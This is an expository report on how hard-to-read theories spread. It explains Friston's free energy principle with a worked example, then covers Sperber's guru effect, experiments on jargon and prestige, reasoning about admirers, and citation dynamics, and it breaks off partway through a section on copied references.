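# How hard-to-read theories spread: the free energy principle, comparable frameworks and AI alignment

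## What the free energy principle says and why it is hard to read

The free energy principle is a theory about how things that last, especially brains and living organisms, keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, proposed it in the mid-2000s as an account of the brain. He later extended it to cells and organisms, and finally to anything distinguishable from its environment. Its central claim is, roughly, that anything that persists behaves as if it had a statistical model of its surroundings and acted to keep its observations probable under that model. Neuroscientists, psychiatrists, biologists, philosophers and some machine-learning researchers use or debate the theory.

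Many of the same people report that they cannot follow it. Other fields have comparable cases, such as Shinichi Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller theory in mathematics and integrated information theory in the study of consciousness. Readers make similar complaints about some theoretical work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). Theories of this kind are opaque frameworks, meaning that most of their interested and trained readers cannot reconstruct the central argument from the original texts.

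Opacity is different from ordinary technical difficulty. Almost nobody can read a research proof in algebraic geometry, but mathematicians with years of training can follow it line by line and agree on what the argument is. Readers of an opaque framework who have the prerequisites still can't get from the premises to the conclusion, or they get there by different routes and disagree about what the conclusion was. Opacity in this sense is a property of a set of texts at a given time, so a better text can remove it. It has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

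The evidence that the free energy principle is hard to read is testimony, some of it from people close to the theory. In *Free energy*, a guide for philosophers, Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022) call the framework "notoriously difficult to understand" and think this has delayed its evaluation. Kirchhoff has published with Friston. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) report that the mathematics and the dense exposition of key papers have often led to confusion in the literature. Scott Alexander, on the blog Slate Star Codex, relayed a story about 15 brain-imaging researchers at Columbia University who spent an hour and a half trying to understand one Friston paper. None of this measures how many readers struggle with the theory, so it remains a judgement that most do.

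### Surprisal and variational free energy

A small example is enough to explain the basic quantities, which are not what makes the theory hard to read. Someone walking in a wood hears a rustle. Before the sound, the walker put the chance of a bear nearby at 0.1. The chance of hearing a rustle is 0.9 if there is a bear and 0.2 if there isn't, since wind or a deer can also cause one. The overall probability of a rustle is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27.

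Surprisal is the negative logarithm of an observation's probability under a model. Here the observation has probability 0.27, so its surprisal is −ln 0.27 = 1.309 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Silence would have had probability 0.73 and a surprisal of 0.315 nats. Friston's papers often call this quantity "surprise", but the term doesn't imply that anyone feels surprised.

Bayes' rule gives the belief the walker ought to hold after the rustle, which statisticians call the posterior: 0.09 / 0.27, or 1/3 for a bear. Suppose the walker is jumpy and settles on 0.5 instead. Variational free energy, F, scores that belief. Write q(w) for the believed probability of each cause w, and p(w, x) for the model's joint probability of that cause and the observation x. Then

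F = Σ q(w) ln [ q(w) / p(w, x) ]

For the jumpy walker this comes to 0.5 ln(0.5/0.09) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.18) = 1.368 nats. That is 0.059 more than the surprisal, and the excess has a precise meaning. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the walker's belief and the posterior, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 1/3) + 0.5 ln(0.5 ÷ 2/3) = 0.059. In general,

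F = surprisal + divergence of the belief from the posterior

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So free energy is never below surprisal, and it equals surprisal when the belief is exactly the Bayesian one.

The same number is also the sum of complexity (how far the belief has moved from where it started) and inaccuracy (how badly the believed causes predict the rustle). Mann and colleagues describe these as penalties for overfitting and for failing to explain the data.

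| Belief in a bear | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy | Excess over surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 (no change) | 0 | 1.459 | 1.459 | 0.150 |
| 1/3 (posterior) | 0.201 | 1.108 | 1.309 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 1.368 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 1.758 | 0.256 | 2.014 | 0.704 |

With two possible causes, Bayes' rule gives the answer in one line, so there is no reason to use F. With millions of interacting causes, calculating the posterior exactly requires adding up all the ways an observation could have come about, which is often beyond any computer. Computing F requires only the belief and the joint model, so a computer can start from a rough belief of some convenient form and improve it step by step. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers did this well before Friston applied it to brains. The name comes from physics, but variational free energy is not the free energy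 of a gas or a battery.

The walker can lower F in two ways. One is to revise the belief from 0.5 to 1/3, which removes only the 0.059. The other is to act, for instance by moving somewhere quiet, which changes the observation and its surprisal. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) identifies revising the belief with perception and changing the observation with action. A walker who acts to lower surprisal seeks out whatever is probable under the model, so the model must also describe what the walker wants or needs. Mann and colleagues consider it unorthodox to read one probability distribution in both ways, and say that doing so needs justification.

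### Markov blankets

Unlike a walker, a bacterium has no beliefs in the everyday sense, so to cover bacteria the theory needs a way to separate inside from outside without referring to psychology. Friston uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside.

The idea of a Markov blanket comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of variables. Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate it with seven numbered nodes. Node 5 depends on nodes 2 and 3. Nodes 6 and 7 depend on node 5, and one of them also depends on node 4. Nodes 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 are the blanket of node 5. Someone who knows those five values learns nothing more about node 5 from the value of node 1.

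For Friston's purposes the blanket has two parts, which makes four kinds of variable. The arrows show the main routes of influence:

```
external  -->  sensory  -->  internal
    ^                            |
    |                            v
    +---------  active  <--------+
```

In the wood, the bear is external, the vibration at the walker's eardrum is sensory, the state of the brain is internal and the muscles are active. Most importantly, the sketch has no arrow directly between the bear and the brain. The bear can affect the brain only through the senses, and the brain can affect the bear only through the muscles. Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013) uses a cell as its example. The cell's surface is sensory, the protein filaments beneath the surface are active, and everything else inside the cell is internal.

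The inside and outside of a cell correlate strongly, as they must if the cell is to respond to anything. The claim is only that this correlation disappears once the states of the blanket are fixed, so it is a mistake, though an easy one, to think of the blanket as a wall. Whether a real cell or brain meets this condition depends on its statistics, and we can't determine that just by seeing a membrane under a microscope.

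### Three claims with one name

People use "the free energy principle" for at least three different things, and much of the confusion starts there.

From the mid-2000s to 2010, the free energy principle was a hypothesis about the brain. Millidge and colleagues describe its argument as intuitive and heuristic. An organism has to stay within a narrow range of states, so it has to keep its long-run average surprisal low. It cannot compute that average, but it can compute free energy, which is never lower than surprisal, so the brain minimizes free energy instead. According to Mann and colleagues, by 2006 Friston had gone from a model of the visual cortex to the claim that minimizing free energy is nearly everything the brain does. The best-known proposed mechanism is predictive coding, in which higher brain areas send down predictions and lower areas send back the errors. These claims are about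 neurons, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

The earlier argument was that systems that fail to minimize free energy cannot survive. In 2013 Friston granted that this was somewhat tautological and argued the reverse, that any system that exists and has a Markov blanket will *appear* to minimize free energy. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) extended this claim to every "thing" that one can statistically distinguish from other things, with sections on quantum, statistical and classical mechanics.

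The argument for this version goes roughly as follows, in the order that Millidge and colleagues give:

1. Describe the system by an equation in which each state changes through a regular flow plus random noise.
2. Assume that the probabilities of the various states have settled down over the period of interest, even though energy keeps passing through. (Physicists call this a nonequilibrium steady state.) Every state now has a fixed probability and so a fixed surprisal.
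3. Rewrite the flow as a slide towards states of lower surprisal plus a circulation among states of equal surprisal. Friston compares the combined motion to walking up a winding mountain path, with probability as the height.
4. Add a Markov blanket. The internal and active states now move according to the surprisal of the system's own states, with no direct reference to anything outside.
5. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over what is going on outside. Pair them up, and let the internal state stand for that distribution. Call the distribution the system's "belief".
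6. Given that pairing, the slide down surprisal is also a slide down free energy, and one can describe the system as inferring its environment.

Step 5 is the most important step philosophically. It adds a second description of the motion without changing the motion itself. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*. They define the belief "stipulatively" as the true distribution over external states, so the divergence is zero by definition and F equals surprisal. In that derivation the jumpy walker's 0.5 can never occur. They ask whether talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing", and answer that it isn't, because under further assumptions the equations match those of Bayesian filters, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy data. Other mathematicians dispute some of the earlier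 steps, and several published versions contained errors.

**Active inference** is a way of building models. The modeller assumes that an agent minimizes free energy, without deriving anything about existence, then writes down the agent's model of its world and simulates what the agent does. Parr, Pezzulo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Five Fristonian Formulae* that ordinary free energy depends on observations, so it cannot rank futures that nobody has observed yet. To choose between future actions, modellers therefore use expected free energy, which is the risk of ending up away from preferred outcomes plus the ambiguity of the observations an action would bring. In one simulation that Friston and colleagues present, an artificial eye has to decide whether a picture shows an upright, inverted or rotated face. It takes eight glances, directed at the spots where it expects to learn most,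 and becomes steadily more confident of the right answer. If a model like this fitted human eye movements badly, that would count against the model but not against the general principle.

Evidence for one of these does not transfer to the others. Mann and colleagues note that the brain hypothesis inherits some support from the success of predictive coding, whereas the general claim has to rest on mathematical proof and find its own empirical support. They also have a good comparison for what is at stake. One can describe a ball bearing as minimizing its gravitational potential energy. One can also find, or imagine, an animal that seeks the lowest ground nearby to avoid predators. Both end up at the bottom of the slope, but it doesn't follow that a single theory explains them, since the animal uses information about its surroundings and the ball does not. A proof that every persisting system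 can be described as inferring things would, by itself, put the brain in the ball's category. To show that brains belong in the animal's takes the neuroscience. (Whether the general principle is even the kind of statement that a test could refute is a separate dispute.)

### Where the difficulty comes from

The most obvious source of difficulty is the number of fields involved. Millidge and colleagues list advanced Bayesian statistics, stochastic thermodynamics, classical physics and differential geometry. Few neuroscientists know all of these, and few physicists know the neuroscience. In a footnote to the 2019 monograph, Friston himself calls it an exercise in self-teaching and "a long, over inclusive paper", and says it borrows conventions from fields in which he is not an expert.

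Then there is the notation, which changes from paper to paper even for the two most basic sets of variables:

| Text | External states | Internal states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friston, 2013 | ψ | λ |
| Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2018 | φ | r |
| Friston and colleagues, 2022 | η | μ |
| Parr and colleagues, 2025 | η | μ |

Worse, the same letter can mean different things in different texts. In 2013, G was a "Gibbs energy", equal to the surprisal of the whole system's state, but in 2022 it was expected free energy. Also in 2022, π stood for all the states that make up a thing, whereas Parr and colleagues use it for a policy (a course of action).

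Missing steps are a more serious problem. Friston himself called the 2013 argument a "heuristic proof", and he describes the preliminaries of the 2019 monograph as not rigorous. Mann and colleagues identify a gap near the very start. Papers commonly justify the move from surprisal to free energy by saying that free energy is an upper bound on surprisal that the organism can evaluate. But surprisal plus any non-negative quantity is an upper bound on surprisal. In the wood example, 1.309 plus 7 is one. There has to be another reason to choose free energy, and the reasons in the literature do not obviously agree. Friston once cited the impossibility of recovering from an image the parts of an object hidden behind another. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy wrote instead that a creature would have to average over infinitely many copies of itself. Mann and colleagues take a third reason from their own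 reading of the mathematics, that surprisal becomes hard to compute in systems with very many dimensions, and this would need its own evidence in each case.

Few concrete examples show readers how to apply the principle to a real system. The 2013 paper and the 2019 monograph both use a simulated "primordial soup" of interacting particles, which shows that the equations can be simulated but gives a biologist little help in deciding which measurable quantities in a real cell belong in which of the four sets. In 2021, Millidge and colleagues found plenty of good tutorials on predictive coding and active inference but few detailed ones on the principle's central claims. Later tutorials and a textbook have filled part of that gap.

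The definitions also change between papers. In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once. By 2022 Friston and colleagues were contrasting "candle flames and concierges" as systems of high and low entropy that the same formalism could describe. The condition a system must meet for the principle to apply has changed too. In 2013 it was ergodicity (the share of time a system spends in a state equals that state's probability), and in 2019 it was weak mixing, a related condition. In *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) it is a nonequilibrium steady state, and the 2022 paper adds a formulation based on the probabilities of whole paths, which need not assume a steady state. The meaning of "active inference" also varies. Kirchhoff and colleagues apply it to every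 system with a Markov blanket, including coupled pendulums, so they use a further term, "adaptive active inference", for what organisms do. Mann and colleagues use it as the name of the whole framework, with the free energy principle as its most famous part.

The range of fields and the changing symbols make the framework tedious to learn, but a patient reader can work through them. The gaps in the argument and the shifting definitions are more serious, because a reader who hits them can't tell whether they have misunderstood or the text is at fault. Two careful readers who started from different papers may also have learned different theories.

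Friston and colleagues call the principle's reputation for difficulty "ironic on three counts". They say the principle is so simple that it is almost a tautology, and that it rests on straightforward results from statistical physics. They add that one of its own tenets is that everything, including the principle itself, must give an account of things that is accurate and as simple as possible. They have a point. Millidge and colleagues, who are much more critical of the details, also think the logical structure is fairly straightforward once someone lays it out, and the six steps above fit on half a page. The 2022 paper also makes the principle easier to follow by keeping to one notation and answering common questions in its footnotes, many of them raised by a reading group working through the 2019 monograph.

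Still, readers already had short outlines. They wanted to know which assumptions each step needs and what words like "belief" commit them to, and being told that the principle is nearly a tautology helps little with either. The paper is also simpler only in a relative sense, since it has 41 numbered equations and opens with stochastic differential equations. Friston and colleagues say that some of their simplifications replace earlier accounts, and they expect that the foundations may change again as simpler interpretations are found. Readers who had already worked through the 2019 monograph therefore had to learn a partly different argument.

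## Why readers credit texts they cannot follow

Many readers who cannot follow an argument credit the text anyway instead of reserving judgement, and some credit it more because they cannot follow it. In *The Guru Effect*, the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (2010) named this habit and proposed a mechanism for it. His gurus are intellectual authorities, and he had particular ones in mind. In the French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), he recalls living in the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, where obscurity inspired respect.

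### The guru effect step by step

Sperber distinguishes internal reasons for a belief, which concern its content, from external reasons, which concern its source. Someone who checks a proof has an internal reason to believe the theorem. In one of Sperber's examples, a pupil doesn't understand the proof that there is no largest prime number, but accepts the theorem because the teacher claims to have proved it. Anyone who opens a book by a famous thinker likewise starts out trusting the author, which is an external reason to believe what the book says.

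A sentence never fully determines its own meaning, so people fill in the rest by assuming that the speaker has something worthwhile to say. If John arrives late and says he missed his bus, listeners understand that he failed to catch it, not that he shot at it and missed. Assuming this is a normal part of understanding and usually works, but it works badly with obscure statements. They allow so many readings that a trusting reader can nearly always find one that confirms the trust. Sperber imagines a fortune-teller who sees a tall man, a bird and sick relatives. The client is amazed, because a very tall man sold the family the turkey for a holiday dinner, and they all fell ill afterwards.

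When someone without authority writes confusingly, readers lower their expectations and give up. When they trust the author, they expect the extra effort to bring an extra reward, since otherwise the author would have put it more simply. If a passage baffles them, either the author had no good reason to be obscure or the thought was too deep for plain words. Readers who trust the author all but rule out the first explanation, so they decide that the passage is deep without having found an interpretation that makes sense of it.

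Sperber objects only when readers treat the supposed depth of a passage as fresh evidence of the author's merit, since that merit was their only reason for thinking it deep. Across a population, he argues, this can become a runaway process. One reader's admiration gives the next an external reason to think the text is deep. The second reader tries harder, finds or supposes depth, and says so, and a third reader then has two admirers to go on. Without anyone lying, esteem can grow far beyond what any of them would have reached alone.

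Sperber allows that the philosophers he quotes may have had important thoughts that they could not express more simply, and that some readers understood them. He argues only that most readers' admiration is poor evidence of whether a text contains such thoughts.

### Communities, circles and markets

Readers of an obscure text often agree about what it means, which the guru effect doesn't explain. The American literary critic Stanley Fish argued in the 1970s that readers agree on a text's meaning because they belong to interpretive communities, groups who share habits of reading. In his best-known example, he left a list of linguists' surnames on the blackboard and told his next class, which was studying religious poetry, that it was a poem. The students saw references to Jacob's ladder in one name and the crown of thorns in another.

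This is only an anecdote from a teacher with a thesis to defend, but it shows that readers can agree because of their shared training rather than because of the text. Two groups reading about an opaque framework can therefore each be confident and consistent while holding different theories, as may happen to people who start from different Friston papers. Vanhoutte's *American French-ness* uses reader-centred criticism of this general kind to interpret how American literature departments adopted French philosophy from the early 1970s under the name "Theory". In Vanhoutte's account, this adoption looked at first like sympathetic close reading but was a more complicated appropriation.

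In Fish's communities, every member reads in the same way. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, had already described a more structured kind of community in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). Fleck's thought collective is a group of people who exchange ideas and share a style of thinking. It has an inner circle of specialists and an outer circle of people who know the work only through them. As a claim spreads outwards, it loses its qualifications and becomes simpler, more vivid and more certain. Specialists then encounter this simplified version as educated opinion, which makes them surer of their own work.

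Fleck's account explains how a claim can come to seem more certain without any new evidence, which Sperber's account of the trusting reader and Fish's classroom example do not. But it fits opaque frameworks imperfectly, because it assumes that the inner circle can follow the argument. With the free energy principle, a psychiatrist may rely on a modeller who relies on a mathematician, and it isn't obvious who belongs in the innermost circle or whether its members agree.

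To examine why some obscure authors become famous and others don't, the sociologist Michèle Lamont (1987), in *How to Become a Dominant French Philosopher*, compared how Jacques Derrida's work gained standing in France and the United States. In France, Derrida wrote for a large cultural public instead of the shrinking group of academic philosophers. That public valued his work as a status symbol and as a sophisticated way of dealing with the politics of the late 1960s, and cultural media did much to spread it. In the United States, professional institutions and journals mattered more, and prestigious literary critics reframed the theory and spread it through literature departments. The arrival of other French authors at the same time also helped, because it meant that a market for such work already existed. *The reception of Derrida's work in France and America* (2010), a chapter with the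 same argument, makes the general claim that a theory gains legitimacy where it can be adapted to local requirements.

Sperber's mechanism requires an existing reputation, and Lamont shows how one can arise. She also explains how one body of work could succeed with two audiences that wanted different things from it. But journals, allies and good timing could help a clear theory in the same way, so her account isn't specifically about opacity. It is also based on the case of a single author, and Lamont presents the general lessons as hypotheses.

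### Experiments on obscurity and prestige

These accounts rely mostly on examples. Psychologists have tested smaller pieces of them, with results that seem at first to conflict.

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics into social science and came to suspect that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. To test this, he recruited 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees through an online labour market (Eriksson 2012, *The nonsense math effect*). Each rated the quality of the research in two real abstracts, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applicants. At the end of one abstract, chosen at random, Eriksson had added a sentence that made no sense in either context, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

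| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall advantage is real but small, less than a quarter of a standard deviation. The medical group is too small to support firm conclusions. Experience of reading research did not protect people, since those who had read over 100 reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100. Training in mathematics may have protected the first group, but Eriksson points out that the experiment did not test this.

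Weisberg, Keil and colleagues had found a similar pattern with brain science in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts short accounts of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that merely restated the finding. Some versions included an irrelevant fact about the brain, for instance that scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe. The brain fact made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when the brain fact was added.

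Later results support a modest version of this. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report two studies in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates rated explanations of a single finding from −2 to 2. Adding the sentence about the brain lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's (−0.04 without it, 0.07 with it). In the second, 430 people, from some with no school diploma to professors of neuroscience, rated explanations of several findings online. As in 2008, the added neuroscience raised ratings mainly among the less expert, but it did so for good and bad explanations alike. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect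 on laypeople.

An earlier study had found that pictures of brains make a text more credible. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people and found a combined effect close to zero.

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque and colleagues suggest that sentences about the brain have this effect because laypeople believe the brain is the best explanation of anything mental. They doubt that the prestige of neuroscience is the reason. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), by Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, because people assumed that it filled gaps in otherwise incomplete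 explanations. This mechanism is closer to Sperber's charity. When participants tried to explain something themselves, they became less generous to poor explanations with jargon and better at judging how much they could explain.

These experiments all add something to a text, but J. Scott Armstrong, a professor at the Wharton School, changed the difficulty of the prose itself. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), he first compared ten management journals and found that the harder ones to read tended to have more prestige among 20 faculty members (a correlation of 0.67). Prestigious journals might just cover harder subjects, so he also rewrote the conclusions of four published papers without changing their content, making an easier version of each and a harder version of two. Then 32 management faculty, most of whom had refereed for journals, rated the competence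 of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1.

The harder versions of the two passages scored 3.6 and 4.1, below the originals' 3.9 and 4.3, though people sometimes take this result as proof that obscurity helps. Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, therefore proposed a threshold beyond which further difficulty does not raise ratings. One reason he offers is that very simple writing doesn't look like science to readers. If he is right, the faculty were marking down prose that looked unscientific rather than admiring prose they could not understand.

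Oppenheimer (2005), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found that harder wording lowered readers' opinions of a text and its author. Seventy-one Stanford undergraduates each judged an excerpt from an application essay for graduate school. When Oppenheimer replaced as many words as possible with their longest synonyms, the average verdict fell from 0.67 to −2.1 on a scale from −7 to 7. In another experiment, with 85 students, simplifying the abstract of a sociology dissertation raised the author's judged intelligence from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, a more recent experiment with 650 people, found that jargon disrupts reading and reduces interest in science even when the text defines the terms.

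One of Oppenheimer's experiments is directly relevant to the guru effect. Thirty-nine students read a paragraph of Descartes in either a simpler or a harder translation. Half were told who had written it, and all rated the author's intelligence out of 7.

| | Simpler translation | Harder translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributed to Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

Descartes's name raised ratings by more than a point and a half. If trust leads readers to take difficulty as a sign of depth, as Sperber argues, the harder translation should have lowered ratings less under Descartes's name, but it didn't. This is weak evidence against Sperber, because there were only about ten students per condition and the harder translation may simply have been worse.

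The conflict between the studies is probably smaller than it looks. Oppenheimer notes that his students were educated and motivated enough to work through the long words to the content, and they could then see that the words were unnecessary. The readers impressed by an irrelevant equation or a mention of a brain region could not assess what they read and gave it the benefit of the doubt. Readers' judgments also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or faintly, because the printer was low on toner. Those with the faded copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they overcorrected for a problem that was plainly not the author's fault. Readers of an opaque framework often blame the subject or their own training, and they might overcorrect in a similar way. This is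 a guess, because nobody in these experiments read a long and truly opaque text.

There is some evidence that readers' judgements of a text affect their judgements of its author. In the mock-jury studies of *The Message or the Messenger*, a more satisfying explanation made the expert witness seem more expert. But the witness's education and experience hardly affected how satisfying jurors found the explanation, which fits badly with the first step of the guru effect. None of these experiments tested the runaway stage, in which readers influence one another over years.

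### What a reader can infer from failure and from admirers

The numbers in this example are invented for this report. Suppose that 90% of readers fail to follow a certain kind of deep text, and 95% fail to follow a confused one. A reader who fails to follow a text should then multiply the odds that it is deep by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who started at even odds should now put the chance that the text is deep at 49%, and someone who started at 90% because the author is famous should still be just under 90%. Failing to follow the text is very weak evidence, so nearly all of the second reader's confidence still comes from the author's reputation.

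Suppose the reader knows ten people who admire the text, and each one's admiration alone warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the ten formed their opinions independently, the ratios multiply to about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power). A reader who began with odds of 10 to 1 against the text should then end at nearly 6 to 1 in favour, a probability of 85%.

But if all ten are deferring to one source, hearing from all of them is no more informative than hearing from that source. The factor should then be at most 1.5, which raises the probability only from 9% to 13%. The factor should be lower still if the source would have praised the text regardless. In practice, some admirers will have worked through the argument and others won't. With three independent readers and seven followers, the factor is about 3.4, which raises the probability to 25%. But all ten sound the same, and a reader who mistakes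 a factor of 1.5 for one of 58 will sincerely join the admirers, so the next reader will count eleven of them.

People who give up on a text without saying so are also evidence about it. Suppose that 200 people tried the text independently, and that everyone who thought they had followed it became an admirer. A deep text should then have about 20 admirers (10%) and a confused one about 10 (5%). If there are ten admirers, each one multiplies the odds that the text is deep by 2, and each of the 190 people who silently gave up multiplies them by 0.947. The product is 0.035, or about 28 to 1 against depth. The same ten admirers can therefore be strong evidence for or against a text, depending on how many others gave up quietly, which readers rarely know.

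### When deference is reasonable

Deference is often sensible, because nobody can check more than a small part of what they rely on. Sperber describes going to a doctor on a strong recommendation and continuing to go because the treatments worked. A record like that justifies trust because failures would have been visible. But trust can still bias how a patient judges the record. A patient who trusts the doctor and expected to be well in three or four days may still count recovery in a week as a success.

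Neuroscientists had a similar reason to take Friston seriously, since many of them already used his methods for analysing brain scans. It made sense for them to spend longer on a baffling paper by him than on one by a stranger. But a good record in one field is better evidence that a new theory deserves the time than that it is correct, and that evidence weakens the further the theory moves from the field. Skill in the statistics of brain imaging is much more relevant to whether the equations are sound than to whether a cell can be said to have beliefs.

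Some ideas also need new language. The word "surprisal" is a small example, since "surprise" would misleadingly suggest a feeling. Sperber gives a better example in Lucie, a child whose teacher tells her that cucumbers are 95% water. Lucie thinks of water as a liquid, and cucumbers don't flow, so the statement makes no sense to her. She is right to believe the teacher and keep thinking about the statement rather than dismiss it, because most children eventually understand how a solid thing can be mostly water.

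Lucie's parents have also told her that God is everywhere, and she believes that without understanding it either. According to Sperber, no one ever fully understands this statement, and even theologians' interpretations of it remain provisional. When Lucie first hears the two statements, she cannot tell which of them can be fully understood. She has to wait and see whether people who once took each statement on trust can later explain it, and whether their explanations agree.

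## How citations spread a framework beyond its readers

Many readers decide whether to trust a theory by how often other researchers cite it, since they can rarely question its admirers one by one. By that measure, Friston's standing is very high. But a citation shows only that an author listed a work, which some authors do after years of study and others after seeing it in someone else's reference list.

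### Friston's citation record

Friston had developed influential methods for analysing brain scans before he proposed the free energy principle. The best known is statistical parametric mapping, which tests each small block of a brain image for a difference between conditions and maps the results. *Karl Friston*, a profile by Prism Global, a company he advises, roughly estimates that over 90% of published brain-imaging papers use the method. Researchers who use it often cite the 1994 paper on it, but citing that paper doesn't imply any opinion about what brains are for.

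In 2016 the search engine Semantic Scholar scored neuroscientists' influence using citations among 2.5 million articles, according to the British Neuroscience Association (BNA, 2016). Prism Global reports that Friston came first, and The Psychologist's *Influential neuroscientists* (2016) confirms that he was in the top ten. Much of this standing came from his work on imaging. Academia Europaea's *Karl Friston*, an older, undated list of his work, has imaging methods in the top five places.

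The free energy principle has since caught up. Friston's most cited paper on it is a 2010 overview in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, "The free-energy principle: a unified brain theory?". Two services that count citations, Exaly's *K J Friston* (2024) and AnswerThis' *Karl John Friston*, give very different totals for it:

| Work | Exaly, February 2024 | AnswerThis, by April 2026 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
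| Free energy overview (2010) | 4,902 | 11,145 | 2.3 |
| Statistical parametric maps (1994) | 8,177 | 10,516 | 1.3 |
| Voxel-based morphometry, an imaging method (2000) | 7,674 | 9,692 | 1.3 |
| Unified segmentation, an imaging method (2005) | 6,855 | 8,506 | 1.2 |
| All of Friston's work | 240,054 | 345,437 | 1.4 |

Part of the difference is time, since Exaly's own count for the 2010 paper had reached 6,171 by March 2026. The rest comes from what each service counts. Databases count citations only from documents they have indexed, and they differ in which preprints, books and theses they include and in how they merge versions of the same paper. Rankless' *Karl Friston* counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited, which gives 195,200 for all his work.

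These differences affect every row, but the free energy paper gains far more than the imaging papers do, probably because a larger share of its citations comes from documents that Exaly leaves out. These may be books, preprints or papers from fields far from medicine, though some could be duplicates. Direct evidence on disciplines is limited. In a 2017 classification by KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, 58% of a cluster of papers on active inference and predictive coding were in neuroscience journals. Papers that merely cite Friston may be spread across more fields.

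The 2010 paper also gained citations faster after February 2024, at least 600 a year compared with about 350 a year before, according to Exaly. Some of the increase could come from Exaly indexing more documents.

*Life as we know it*, the 2013 paper that extends the argument to anything with a Markov blanket, had 546 citations in Exaly when the 2010 overview had 6,171. So people who cite Friston on free energy are far more likely to cite the overview, which covers the brain hypothesis, than the derivation of the general claim. We can infer little from the overview's popularity about how many of them have read the derivation or would accept it.

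### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that scientists give more credit to colleagues who are already eminent. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have much receive more. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, built a similar idea into a model of citation. In its simplest form, the chance that the next citation goes to paper i is

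P(i) = (kᵢ + 1) / Σ (kⱼ + 1)

where kᵢ is the number of citations the paper already has and the sum runs over all the papers in the field. Without the added 1, a new paper could never get its first citation.

Suppose one paper has 100 citations and another has 10. If one of them receives the next citation, the probability that it is the first paper is 101/112, or about nine in ten. After 112 more citations to the pair, the expected totals are 201 and 21, so the gap doubles from 90 to 180 even though neither paper has changed.

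Early luck matters a great deal in this model. If two equally good papers both start with no citations, Price's formula makes every split of the first 100 citations between them equally likely, from 100–0 to 0–100. One of them therefore ends up with at least 90 in about 22% of cases. If authors chose between the papers by tossing a coin each time, a split that lopsided would practically never happen.

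Real citation counts are this uneven, but that alone doesn't prove the model right, since better papers would also be cited more. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang separated the two explanations in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014). They compared papers that biomedical scientists had published before winning a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similar papers by scientists who had not won one. Winning could not change the quality of papers already published, so any extra citations afterwards must come from status. The winners' papers did gain extra citations, but the effect was small and brief. It was larger where a paper's quality was uncertain.

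That last result is the most relevant to hard-to-read frameworks, because their readers are nearly always uncertain about quality. The test would be hard to repeat on the free energy principle, because Friston was already eminent when he proposed it and there is no period before he was well known to compare with.

### Copied references

Authors might behave as Price's formula describes partly because they copy references from each other. In *Read before you cite!*, M. V. Simkin and V. P. Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used misprints to estimate how often this happens. Someone who makes a new mistake in a page number might have had the original paper in hand, but someone who repeats another author's mistake has probably copied the reference.

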